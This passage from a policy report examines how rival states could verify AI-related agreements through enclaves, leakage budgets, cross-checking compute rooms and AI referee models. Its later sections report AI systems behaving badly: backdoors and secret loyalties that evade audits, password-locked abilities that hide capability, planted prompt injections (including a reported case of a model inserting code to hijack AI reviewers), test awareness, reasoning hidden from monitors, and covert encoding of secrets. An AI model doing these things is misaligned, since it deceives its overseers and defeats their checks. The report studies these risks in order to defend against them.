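|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 20% | 3% | 0.64, 0.62 | 62.5%, 57.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 12% | 1% | 0.81, 0.80 | 72.0%, 67.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% | 21% | 2% | 0.73, 0.71 | 65.1%, 64.5% |

The other two tasks gave similar results, except that Gemma's score for finding common categories fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The defences also take time. The models needed 2 to 3 seconds to answer a question about a document. Checking the answer added 8.6 seconds and rewriting it another 29.4, so a rewritten answer took about 40 seconds, a delay that would hardly matter in an inspection.

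The remaining leaks matter more because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 3 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. Duddu and He acknowledge that the true leak rates may also be higher. They counted only secrets that an automatic tool had found in the documents, such as names, places, dates and contact details. A laboratory's most valuable secret may be an idea about how to train a model, which is much harder to recognise in a paraphrase. Answers that pass the check also go out unaltered, so they could still contain the kind of hidden trace that Fairoze and colleagues found.

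Duddu and He padded every output to a fixed length so that the time taken would not reveal the length of the answer. In the database task, they also had the model read every record in the same order for every question, which cut an observer's chance of picking out a relevant record from 63 to 5 per cent. They consider this too slow for databases of more than about 100,000 records. They did not study other side channels of enclaves or test larger models, though they expect the method to extend to larger models.

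### An auditor with four possible answers

Antony Rowstron of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, instead limited the answers the model can give. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system that inspects a prover's private files on behalf of a verifier. At the start, the prover commits to a hash of every file and sets a maximum number of questions, typically 40. The verifier then sends questions to an auditor, a program that runs in an enclave and uses a language model. The auditor searches and reads the files and answers each question with True, False, Unsure or Error.

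A fixed filter blocks every reply except the permitted ones, so if the verifier tricked the auditor into copying out a file, the filter would block the copy. The auditor writes a full account of its reasoning but encrypts it so that only the prover can read it. These measures don't stop a prover from planting instructions in its files to mislead the auditor.

Rowstron tried the system on the published code of 21 computer science projects, which he treated as secret. The verifier had five broad questions, such as whether the code did what the accompanying paper described. Its own model broke these into 23 to 54 narrower questions per project, and each audit took 20 to 85 minutes.

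The system did well at judging whether the code and the paper matched. When Rowstron deliberately supplied the wrong paper, it answered No all 42 times to the two questions that depended on the paper. With the right papers, it gave five answers he had not expected, but they seemed correct on inspection.

The system was less consistent on questions of judgement, such as whether the code was complete or of professional quality. These questions did not depend on the paper, yet 18 of the 63 answers changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. In one project, the source files were empty shells. The system correctly answered that the code did not implement the paper, but it also called the code complete. It made this mistake because it carried nothing over from one broad question to the next, a restriction that protects secrets but here made the inspection worse.

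The prototype would not yet suit two rival states. Rowstron only simulated the enclave, and the auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro over the internet, so Google could see the files even though the verifier could not. He suggests running a smaller model inside the enclave, which he says would be more private but less capable.

### How many bits an answer can carry

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer chosen from k options reveals at most log₂(k) bits, whatever the question, so the limit is 1 bit for two options and 2 bits for four. For a series of questions, this limit is multiplied by the number of questions. Rowstron's 40 four-option questions therefore reveal at most 80 bits, and 1,000 such questions would reveal at most 2,000.

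A verifier who could ask anything would use the four words as a code. It might tell the auditor to reply True if the first two bits of an encryption key are 00, False if they are 01, Unsure if they are 10 and Error if they are 11. At that rate, 128 questions would spell out a 256-bit key. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive a general minimum for the number of questions N that an attacker needs to identify one of K equally likely strings:

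N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

Here, I is the number of bits leaked per question and ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept. For a 256-bit key, 2 bits per question and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives 127 questions. The crude code is therefore almost as good as the best possible attack.

After 40 questions, 176 bits of the key would still be unknown, far too many to guess. But four sessions of 40 questions would be more than enough to reveal the whole key, so a cap on each session would not protect the key if the verifier could keep opening new sessions.

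Free text has a much larger capacity. Each token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a 300-token answer could carry nearly 5,000 bits, or 19 such keys. Normal prose leaves most of that capacity unused, but an attacker can exploit some of it without making the answer look strange. In one experiment by Fairoze and colleagues, planted instructions made an assistant encode a nine-digit social security number as counts of exclamation marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote the number openly, but it revealed all nine digits in 29 of 70 trials.

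Releasing extra information about how the model reached its answer is also dangerous. Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models to extract hidden instructions, get round safety rules or recover deleted knowledge. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. They needed about a hundred if they also saw the probabilities the model gave to each token, and a few dozen if they saw its full reasoning. An inspector's reasoning would help the verifier judge whether a verdict was sound, but it would be one of the riskiest things to release.

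The delay before an answer can also reveal information. If a reply could arrive in any of 20 different minutes, its timing could reveal up to 4.3 bits, twice as much as the reply itself. Rowstron suggests making every reply take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but he did not build this. At 20 minutes each, forty questions would take more than 13 hours.

All these figures are upper limits. If B is already 99 per cent sure that A is complying, a yes-or-no answer gives B only 0.08 bits of information on average. But A cannot rely on that, because a question written to extract a secret could make every answer as informative as the limit allows.

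### Approving questions and setting a budget

Limiting the number of bits that answers reveal protects long secrets well. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 128 billion bits, so copying it through answers with four options, which carry two bits each, would take 64 billion questions. The limits do little to protect short secrets. Whether A has started to use a particular training technique is a single bit, and the month of its next model release is less than four bits. A therefore has to control what B asks as well as how often.

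Rowstron suggests that the prover could approve each question before the auditor sees it. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes a stricter procedure for monitoring chatbot users. Both parties sign a plan, the enclave evaluates only questions in the plan, and both parties must sign again to change it.

A cannot easily approve B's questions in the biological weapons test, because B does not want A to see them. A related proposal, *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, describes a mechanism that might help. In its example, a model inside the enclave compares one party's hidden instructions with a published policy, and nothing else runs unless they comply. A could similarly approve a rule that B may ask only about biological weapons, without ever seeing the questions. A would then have to rely on a model's judgement to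 enforce the rule.

A model could use its answer to an approved question to leak other information. A reader commenting on the proposal imagined a model that secretly favours the inspecting side and reports a false violation whenever it sees a certain training technique. This would reveal something that nobody had agreed to disclose. The cap limits such a leak to a bit or two per answer, but it does not control what information those bits carry.

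The parties could combine these rules in a leakage budget, a maximum number of bits that the arrangement may reveal over a stated period. *OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) stresses that individually harmless releases can add up, including when several recipients pool what they have learned. A budget for B should therefore count every earlier session and anything B's allies learn from their own inspections.

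Suppose A submits 12 new models a year to B's test, which has 200 questions. If B learns only whether each model passed, the test reveals at most 12 bits a year. A score out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it would reveal up to 6.7 bits per model, or about 80 bits a year. Reporting whether each answer was right or wrong would reveal up to 2,400 bits a year. The extra detail would help B, since a score shows whether a model passed narrowly and the results for each question show which dangerous subjects it knows about. But it would also tell B more about what A's models can do in general.

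A tight budget can leave an inspection unfinished. Seven of Rowstron's 21 audits used more than 40 questions in total, so a cap of 40 per project would have cut those seven short. A tight budget also makes mistakes harder to correct, because a bare "fail" doesn't show whether A broke the rule or the model misread a file.

*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes releasing a single bit per run, perhaps one a week, and letting the accused party appeal by submitting further evidence to the enclave. The outcome of each appeal also reveals information, so it has to count against the budget. The paper also proposes a public log in which a model describes each successful appeal in a few words. Between rival states, these descriptions would create a way to leak information that the one-bit limit is meant to block, so it would be safer for the model to choose from a short fixed list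 of reasons.

Rowstron's solution is to give the full explanation only to the prover, who already knows the secrets in it. That works for an audit of files, but in the biological weapons test the explanation would have to discuss both B's questions and the answers of A's model, so neither state could safely receive it. A would have to find out for itself why its model had failed.

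## Shared computing when the parties do not trust the same chips

Limits on a model's answers protect States A and B only if the computer enforces them, and neither state will rely on a chip that the other could have sabotaged. Several researchers have therefore designed systems in which each side relies on its own computer and uses it to check the other's.

### Why nobody can prove a chip clean

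A leading AI processor has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. In principle, an inspector could photograph the top layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off, and repeat the process for each layer below. But the inspector would learn little about other chips this way, because there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical.

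Taking chips apart at random helps detect sabotage that requires altering many of them. If A had to alter a tenth of its chips to cheat, an inspector who dismantled 50 would miss all the altered ones only 0.5 per cent of the time. But a single altered chip may be enough to copy the secrets passing through a machine. If one chip in a thousand is altered, an inspector who dismantles 50 will miss it 95 per cent of the time.

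The two states could instead watch the chips being made. But the manufacturer TSMC and designers such as Nvidia owe their lead partly to trade secrets, and their governments would treat exposing those secrets as an economic and even a military risk. Inspectors can reliably image older chips with a single layer and larger parts, but these are much slower. Harack and colleagues expect AI processors and the links between them, which have improved most in recent years, to lose the most speed.

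Small devices have similar problems. Cankaya points out that equipment for reading a fibre-optic cable needs a sophisticated processor to turn light into bits. A country needs years and expensive infrastructure to secure the supply of such processors well enough for its own security agencies, and a rival would still not trust the processors.

Suspicion can do damage even without sabotage. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states may abandon mutual verification because they think the monitoring is too likely to be subverted. It suggests that, as a last resort, they switch off their AI chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm that no power is reaching them. This would work without trusted electronics, but the states would lose everything they could have earned by running the chips.

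### The evaluation room

Cankaya's design needs no digital chip that both sides trust. The parts that both must be able to inspect are simple, such as glass fibres, optical filters and walls. The fibres connect at least three small clusters of computers in a sealed room inside A's data centre. The room has no outside network connection except a few controlled fibres. A trusts one cluster, B trusts another and a third party trusts the last. The clusters come from separate supply chains and share as little code and design as possible, so that one hidden flaw is unlikely to affect all of them. The room might hold only three server racks.

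Every input reaches all three clusters through an optical splitter. The simplest kind is two or more fibres with their glass cores fused together, so light entering one continues into the others. It contains no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope. An inspector who has doubts can swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

B sends its requests into the room over a one-way fibre link, which has a laser only at B's end and a light detector only at the room's end. An optical isolator between them lets light through only towards the room. A also monitors the fibre through its own splitters, and any light travelling backwards would reveal an attempt to smuggle data out.

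Nothing leaves the room unless the clusters' outputs match. This protects A's weights, which B's cluster has to handle in readable form. If B programmed its cluster to send them out, A's cluster would not produce the same output, so the weights would stay in the room. The rule also protects B, because A's cluster cannot issue a false "pass" by itself. A majority vote would be less safe for A, since B and the third party could outvote A by programming their clusters to release the same secret.

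B's cluster could hide a message even in a correct verdict of "pass" by slightly varying the colour of the light or the timing of the pulses. To remove these variations, A receives the signal on its own equipment, converts it to electricity and re-sends it with its own laser, in batches or at random times. A could change the verdict when re-sending it, so another splitter returns a copy of the re-sent signal to B's cluster, which compares it with the original.

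Trust is also a problem within each cluster, because running a large model takes fast, complicated chips, and B may not fully trust even the ones it bought for itself. Cankaya divides the work between an "instructor" and an "executor". The instructor is a small computer, simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it does only what it should. It stores the evidence, assigns tasks and compares the results. The executor, which can be an ordinary AI server, does the heavy calculation.

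When the room repeats a calculation that A says it has already done, the instructor gives the executor the input but not A's claimed result. A sabotaged executor therefore has to do the calculation to get the right answer and can't simply return the number A wants.

### One question from the biological weapons test

Suppose B wants to put a question from its biological weapons test to A's new model. A loads the weights into the room, and each instructor hashes them and checks the result against the hash A gave B earlier. The question goes to all three clusters. Each executor runs the model and returns an answer, and a program that both states have approved grades each answer.

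The grade itself stays in the room, and after all 200 questions each cluster produces only one word, "pass" or "fail". If the three words match, A's equipment sends the verdict to both states at an agreed time, and the clusters then wipe their memories.

This test requires more of the room than the checks Cankaya designed it for. In those checks, B sends in only hashes that identify which of A's past computations it wants to examine, so A can safely watch them arrive. Here, though, B's questions are secret, so B cannot send them over a fibre that A is watching. Encrypting them would not be enough, because A's cluster has to read them and A may have kept a copy of the cluster's keys. B would probably have to carry the questions in on a sealed drive and then make sure that nothing leaked from A's cluster, even though A owns the building.

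The check can also end without a verdict. If A does not supply the weights, or they do not match the earlier hash, A has failed. If the room repeats a past calculation and gets a different result from the one A recorded, the cause could be a false record, a technical fault or a different computation from the one A declared, and the states have to investigate. If the clusters produce different results, no output is released, and an investigation also begins.

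A could exploit this rule by programming its cluster to block every "fail". B would then receive no verdict, which is suspicious, so a covert adversary could not do this often. B could also misuse the rule to spy. Its cluster might search A's files for a particular training technique and deliberately give the wrong word if it finds one. The missing verdict would then give B one bit of information that A never agreed to reveal. Cankaya proposes that the states agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate.

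The limit must account for the timing of faults as well as their number. With 12 verdicts a year and one tolerated fault, B's cluster can fail on any one of the 12 or on none. These 13 possible patterns can carry up to 3.7 bits, enough for B to learn the month of A's next model release. Two tolerated faults would allow 79 patterns, or 6.3 bits.

Announcing which cluster had disagreed would help investigators, but it would also reveal more. Cankaya leaves the investigation procedure to the negotiators. Harack and colleagues suggest that, if automatic checks can't settle a dispute, a human assessor could examine the secret material and report a single bit, perhaps with a flag visible from far outside the building. The assessor might then have to agree not to work for any government or leading AI company for several years. In the extreme case, the assessor would live and work in isolation for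 years, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most situations.

### Making different machines give the same answer

Requiring outputs to match is useful only if properly working machines agree. AI processors often do not, because they round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might have to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

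A GPU divides a long sum among many small units that work at the same time. The order in which it combines their results depends on the type of chip, the software and often the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different total. Even a tiny difference can change which word the model chooses next, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

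Ordinary processors can also give different results for the same computation. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured this in software that turns text into numbers for searching. Results on x86 and ARM, the two main processor families, differed by about two parts in ten million. When the software used a less precise number format to save memory, a result could change by up to 0.03 depending on which other texts were in the same batch.

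Most of these differences would not affect a verdict of "pass" or "fail". They would change it only if the model's score was close to the pass mark, which is also when the verdict is most likely to be contested. A dishonest party could also blame rounding for a mismatch, or hide a message in differences that everyone else dismissed as noise.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) finds that most of the apparent randomness in AI inference is predictable. Cankaya ran models from several developers on rented Nvidia GPUs with standard software. When he kept the conditions the same, the results matched to the last bit, even on different cards from two cloud companies. The exceptions came from a few routines used for compressed models. These routines add partial results in whatever order the parallel units finish. For one of these models, switching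 to another routine removed the mismatches.

To make a calculation repeatable, A therefore has to record the GPU type, the exact weights, how it divided the work among its GPUs, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while the model runs, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates a GPU's rounding. It adds numbers in the order built into the chip and looks up the chip's exact output for certain functions in tables. The table for the exponential function takes up four gigabytes. He compared the program with four types of Nvidia GPU on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. When the GPUs used Nvidia's open-source arithmetic routines, the program matched all four exactly. In one test, all 71 million intermediate values were identical.

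Nvidia's standard library was harder to imitate because it switches between routines according to the size of the calculation, so Cankaya had to catalogue which routine it uses for which size. Some gaps remained: on the H100, with an input of only 100 tokens, the library used a proprietary routine that he had not modelled, and about 38 per cent of the values in one step differed.

With this program, B's cluster would not need any Nvidia chips, which would make the test much more secure. If all three executors used Nvidia GPUs, a single backdoor in them could produce the same false "pass" three times, and the cross-check would miss it. B could instead run the test on processors it had made itself, as long as they imitated the rounding of the chips in A's cluster.

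This would be slow but practical for a small test. Suppose B asks 200 questions, each using 6,000 tokens including the answer, and A's model uses 100 billion weights for each token. By Cankaya's figures, the basic arithmetic would take one large server processor about four hours. He expects imitation to multiply the work by at least ten, which would bring the time to nearly two days or more.

The program has so far imitated only Nvidia chips running inference. It also handles only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, whereas most leading models use only some. Cankaya inspected the code of one such leading model and found no type of arithmetic that his program lacked, so he expects the method to work for these models too. If A used Chinese chips, someone would first have to study their rounding in the same detail.

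Developers can also write software that gives the same result at any batch size. Cankaya reports that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab lost about 20 per cent of its throughput this way, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims very little loss for its V4 model.

### Two ways for A to prove what it has computed

In work from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues describe an ideal they call verifiable confidential computing, in which nobody else can see what one party computes, but that party can later prove exactly and completely what it did. No existing system achieves this, and they propose two ways to approach it.

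Both require a separate, neutral data centre. While A's machines are working, equipment in A's data centre produces hashes of the data, which go to B. Later, A encrypts the data and sends it to the neutral centre. A program there checks that the data matches the hashes, runs B's secret tests on it, reports the results to both states and then deletes the data.

One proposal is to take the hashes from the enclaves in A's processors. Some leading chips already have the necessary features, so A and B could start quickly, but they would have to accept that enclaves are weak against a state that has physical control of the machine. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), enclaves on AI chips still need research and development before governments can use them to verify workloads.

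The other proposal takes the hashes from devices on the network cables, so it doesn't matter who made A's AI chips. A device that only copies and hashes traffic can use older chips that both sides can inspect, or that they make together. A, B and a third party could each install a device if they still can't agree on one, and all three would be alerted if the hashes differed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for such a gateway. If A used both enclaves and network devices, a cheat would have to defeat two unrelated roots of trust.

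Even with the network devices, Harack and colleagues' design still needs a trusted chip, because it relies on enclaves inside the neutral data centre, where both states' secrets are present at once. China would have the same doubts as before about an American enclave there. Cankaya's three clusters could replace the enclaves, and this combination seems stronger than either design alone.

### Where the machines should stand

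Cankaya would prefer a room in each of A's data centres, so that A's secrets never leave the building, even encrypted. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral, mutually verified data centre. A third country or an international institution would run it, both states would inspect and monitor it, and nothing would go in or out without the consent of both.

This proposal combines a neutral location with joint guarding. The two are easier to judge separately, because either could be used without the other. A and B could jointly guard a site on the territory of one of them, or leave a site in a neutral country to local guards.

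| Site | Who could seize it | Who could tap it | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room inside A's data centre | A, at any time | Mainly A, which owns the walls, cables and power supply | A |
| Third country with local guards | The host country | The host, or a rival that bribes or hacks the guards | The host |
| Site guarded by both A and B | The country where it stands, by force | Either side, if it gets past the other's guards | The country that supplies the power, and A or B if each has the right to wipe the machines |

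A room in A's building suits checks in which only A has secrets. If A seized the room, it would gain little except B's equipment, and B would know at once that the agreement was over. B's cluster is the greater danger, because it processes A's weights, which B wants. Cankaya says there is practically no tolerance for leakage to the verifier, and every extra room is another place where a leak could happen. If the room also holds B's test questions, A's control of the building becomes a serious problem for B.

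If the computing centre is in a third country, neither rival controls the building, but both depend on the host. Harack and colleagues doubt that the host would gain much diplomatic power. They suggest using several centres in different countries, so that no host could win concessions by threatening to close its own. A would have to send its weights abroad, perhaps encrypted, and deliver the key separately.

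Joint guards would make secret tampering harder, but they could not stop an army. Harack and colleagues compare such a site to an embassy, which its own state defends but the host can take by force. The host can also decide which people and equipment reach the building and monitor signals coming from it.

For this reason, each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy all the memory in the centre without asking the other. That would protect the secrets in a raid. It would also let A destroy a test its model was about to fail, though A would almost certainly look guilty.

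For the biological weapons test, a jointly guarded site in a neutral country seems the best choice, because A's weights and B's questions are both at risk. Harack and colleagues also lean towards a neutral host. They point out that cutting the site off from all networks remains difficult, because the two governments need information from the site to be sure that nobody has tampered with it, and any sensor that reports to them could also leak secrets.

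### What people have built, and the likely cost

Cankaya's design for the room is a working draft, and he does not report that anyone has built it. Many of the parts, including the splitters and one-way links, are ordinary products. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft already use several computers that compare results before acting, mainly to catch accidental faults. Such faults are unlikely to hit every computer in the same way at once, but a saboteur would try to cause the same fault in all of them.

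The closest prototype that Cankaya found is TrustGuard, from Princeton University. A small device called a sentry repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic and releases the output only if the results agree. TrustGuard's designers tested it in simulation and built a sentry on a reprogrammable chip, using 3,543 lines of hardware code. The code is short enough that its correctness could be proved mathematically, but the design assumes that everyone trusts a single sentry. Another system, SAFER PATH, spreads a program across many untrusted processors. Its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip, so it did not test whether using machines from different suppliers would protect against sabotage.

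The program that imitates GPU rounding works, but only on a small model, and it has not been optimized for speed. The neutral data centre and the design in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* are still only proposals. That design also avoids relying on trust in the other side's hardware, and it limits how much of A's network traffic can go unexplained.

Cankaya lists several unsolved practical problems. Each party has to install its cluster without giving the others a chance to tamper with it. The room needs electricity, but a power line can carry signals out. The parties also have to agree on who builds the device that produces the light for the splitters. It is also unclear how network devices that check one another could raise an alarm that a hostile state could not suppress.

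Nobody has published a full cost estimate. Cankaya's design requires the equipment for checking a data centre to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to install. No one has yet shown that the design can meet these requirements. Cankaya expects most of the room to use standard parts, except possibly for custom chips for the instructors.

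Harack and colleagues think that a focused effort might produce the network devices in as little as several months, and that a complete system for checking the work of data centres would take a few years. Adding new safeguards to AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and data centres would have to replace their stock. They think construction of a neutral data centre could start at once. The main technical obstacle is security, because no publicly known method can protect such a building against the most capable states.

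## Whether both sides can trust the model itself

If three computers from three suppliers run the same model on the same files, they will return the same verdict even when it is wrong. Matching outputs show that nobody tampered with the calculation, but not that the model interpreted the files correctly or that its developer hadn't trained it to favour one side. The design by Shumailov and colleagues assumes that somebody has already vetted the model and found no backdoors.

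When a model reads one party's secrets and gives another party a verdict, four things can make that verdict unreliable: a loyalty that someone planted in the model, an unintended bias towards one country, ordinary mistakes, and text in the files that misleads the model.

### Loyalties planted in training

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. State A might supply a referee that assesses files normally but answers "compliant" whenever a file contains four particular words in a row. A list of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ such sequences, too many for State B to find the right one by trial and error.

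Planting a backdoor takes little effort. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite work by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. People other than the developer can also plant one. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later let users get past the model's safety rules.

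Banerjee and Aarne worry more about secret loyalties, where a model serves someone's interests in many situations without needing a fixed trigger. They think today's models aren't capable enough for the full version, but Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a limited one in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 to encourage users with extreme views to commit violence or sabotage, but only when this would help one particular politician. The models did so in about 70 per cent of conversations that met these conditions, and in at most 1 per cent when the politician was someone else.

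Lamerton and Roger then questioned each model 150 times, as an outside auditor would. An auditor who didn't know which politician the model served found nothing, even when given a description of the circumstances that triggered the behaviour. An auditor who knew the politician exposed the loyalty in five to nine of the 150 attempts.

B would start with that advantage, since a loyalty planted by A would presumably serve A. B could also ask thousands of times. But the loyalty became harder to find when Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with far more harmless ones. At most one attempt in 150 then succeeded, although the models still acted on the loyalty in 56 to 65 per cent of suitable conversations. A well-funded state could probably hide a loyalty better.

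Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated samples of the data for suspicion. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven with the top rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the top rating was. The samples were small, though finding a single poisoned conversation would justify an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that other researchers have planted traits using data that looks innocent. B would also need to see A's training data, which A will want to keep secret.

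B could instead examine the numbers inside the model. Lamerton and Roger mention earlier work in which simple tests of this kind detected backdoors, though nobody knows whether they would work on a model trained to defeat them. The two states would also have to agree on what the results meant. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear inspectors use physical measurements that any trained expert can validate. Methods for reading a model's internals don't yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

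Banerjee and Aarne recommend four defences: securing the developer's computers, auditing the data, auditing the model, and controlling the model during use in case it is compromised. They consider all four underdeveloped. Only the last works without the developer's cooperation, so it suits rivals best. For example, limits on the output stop a disloyal referee from writing out A's secrets, but they don't stop it from giving the wrong verdict.

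The model being inspected may also have hidden abilities. Harack and colleagues describe training code that locks most of a model's abilities behind a password. A's model could then fail to answer B's questions about biological weapons during the test, but answer them later for anyone who had the password. Inspecting the training code and data might reveal the lock, but the code may be the most sensitive thing A has.

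### A lean towards one country

An AI referee can favour one side even if nobody planned it. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026) compared seven open models before and after the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, by making them choose between countries in paired scenarios. Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China before this training but favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. The French model Mistral favoured France only when the questions were in French, so a referee that seems neutral in English might still be biased when it reads Chinese.

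Other tests have found different leanings. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, sent 12 American and 12 Chinese models the same requests for help gaining power or taking it from someone, and swapped the nationalities of the people involved. The models were slightly more willing to help weaken the American side than the Chinese side. Refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, and models from both countries leaned the same way. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires about values to ten models from each country. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and writing the questions in Chinese changed this only slightly.

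None of these experiments had a model judge a treaty violation, but they suggest that a developer's nationality is a poor predictor of its model's bias. A and B would therefore have to measure the referee's bias directly. They could adapt the method of Martorell and colleagues by giving the referee the same evidence twice, with the two countries' names swapped, and counting how often the verdict changed. Detecting a difference of one or two percentage points would take a thousand or more pairs. Rival companies could run the same test with their own names.

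In a real inspection, a program could also remove the names of countries and companies before the referee read the files, but this would only partly help. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a backdoored model that recognises American software by how programmers write comments and name variables, and an unintended bias could depend on similar clues.

### Mistakes on hard material

Models are fairly reliable judges of short texts when the question is narrow. Martorell and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to decide whether each reply was a refusal. On 60 examples, it agreed with the majority of human labellers 88 per cent of the time, which was within the range of the labellers themselves. Lamerton and Roger used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to detect disloyal replies, and it agreed with their own labels in 45 of 50 conversations. All five errors were false positives. In one difficult group, it flagged 19 of 100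 conversations, but they estimate that only about 13 should have been flagged.

An inspection is likely to be harder than this because the files are longer and less familiar, and one party may have made them confusing on purpose. Even very capable models make errors of judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a biology exercise, such as overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work. A referee with this fault would be a poor judge of whether a laboratory had found a new training method.

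The main remedy is to ask easier questions. An ordinary program can answer "Did any training run use more than the agreed amount of computing?", but "Is this project mainly for weapons?" requires a model and will produce more mistakes. For questions that require a model, A and B could each write sample cases, agree on the right answers, and measure the referee's error rate before relying on it.

### Instructions hidden in the files

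A language model takes in its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a file for an instruction. Planting such a sentence is known as prompt injection. A might use a comment in its code to tell any reviewer to treat the next section as approved. In the biological weapons test, A could train its model to end each answer with a note assuring the grader that the answer was harmless.

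AI systems have already tried this on other AI systems. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, with hidden instructions meant to hijack any AI assistant that reviewed it. The developer rejected the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. If A's programmers use AI agents, those agents might plant such traps in A's files without orders from any official.

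Fairoze and colleagues used planted text to make an assistant leak a secret number. A fixed list of permitted answers would block such a leak, but it wouldn't stop planted text from changing the answer from "violation" to "compliant".

A program could strip the comments out of A's code before the referee reads it, or run the inspection with and without them and compare the verdicts. It also helps if A commits to a hash of its files before it learns which model will read them, because A then can't tailor the text to that model. A also can't quietly remove a planted instruction afterwards, so anyone who later examined the files would find proof of cheating, which should worry a covert adversary.

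### Testing a referee that suspects a test

B would want to try the referee on sample cases first. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion, but Anthropic's own audit found signs inside the model, in 43 per cent of transcripts, that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32 to 36 per cent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little idea of how the choices changed, or by how much. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026),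 Anthropic and AISI also disagree on whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they knew about the test.

A perfect score on B's sample cases would therefore prove little if the referee could tell them apart from a real inspection. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's related concern that a model might deliberately do badly in a test, on its own initiative or because someone told it to.

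A referee is easier to test than a general assistant because all its work arrives in the same form. The states could mix cases with known answers into real inspections, with nothing to distinguish the two. If the referee then treated every case as a possible test, it would treat the real ones that way too, and its test results would be a fair guide to its behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents methods for measuring how well a model can tell an evaluation from real use, and A and B could apply them to the referee. No such test would catch a backdoor if A saved the trigger for an important inspection.

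Reading the referee's written reasoning is also becoming a weaker check. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any working, including ones that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

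### Which model to choose

If the referee is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, both states can study it for as long as they like and use its hash to confirm that the right model is running. But Shumailov and colleagues warn that open models make it easy to prepare misleading inputs offline, so A could keep editing its files until its private copy of the model accepted them. The states could approve several open models and choose one at random after A had committed to its files. To be sure of passing, A would then need files that all the models would accept.

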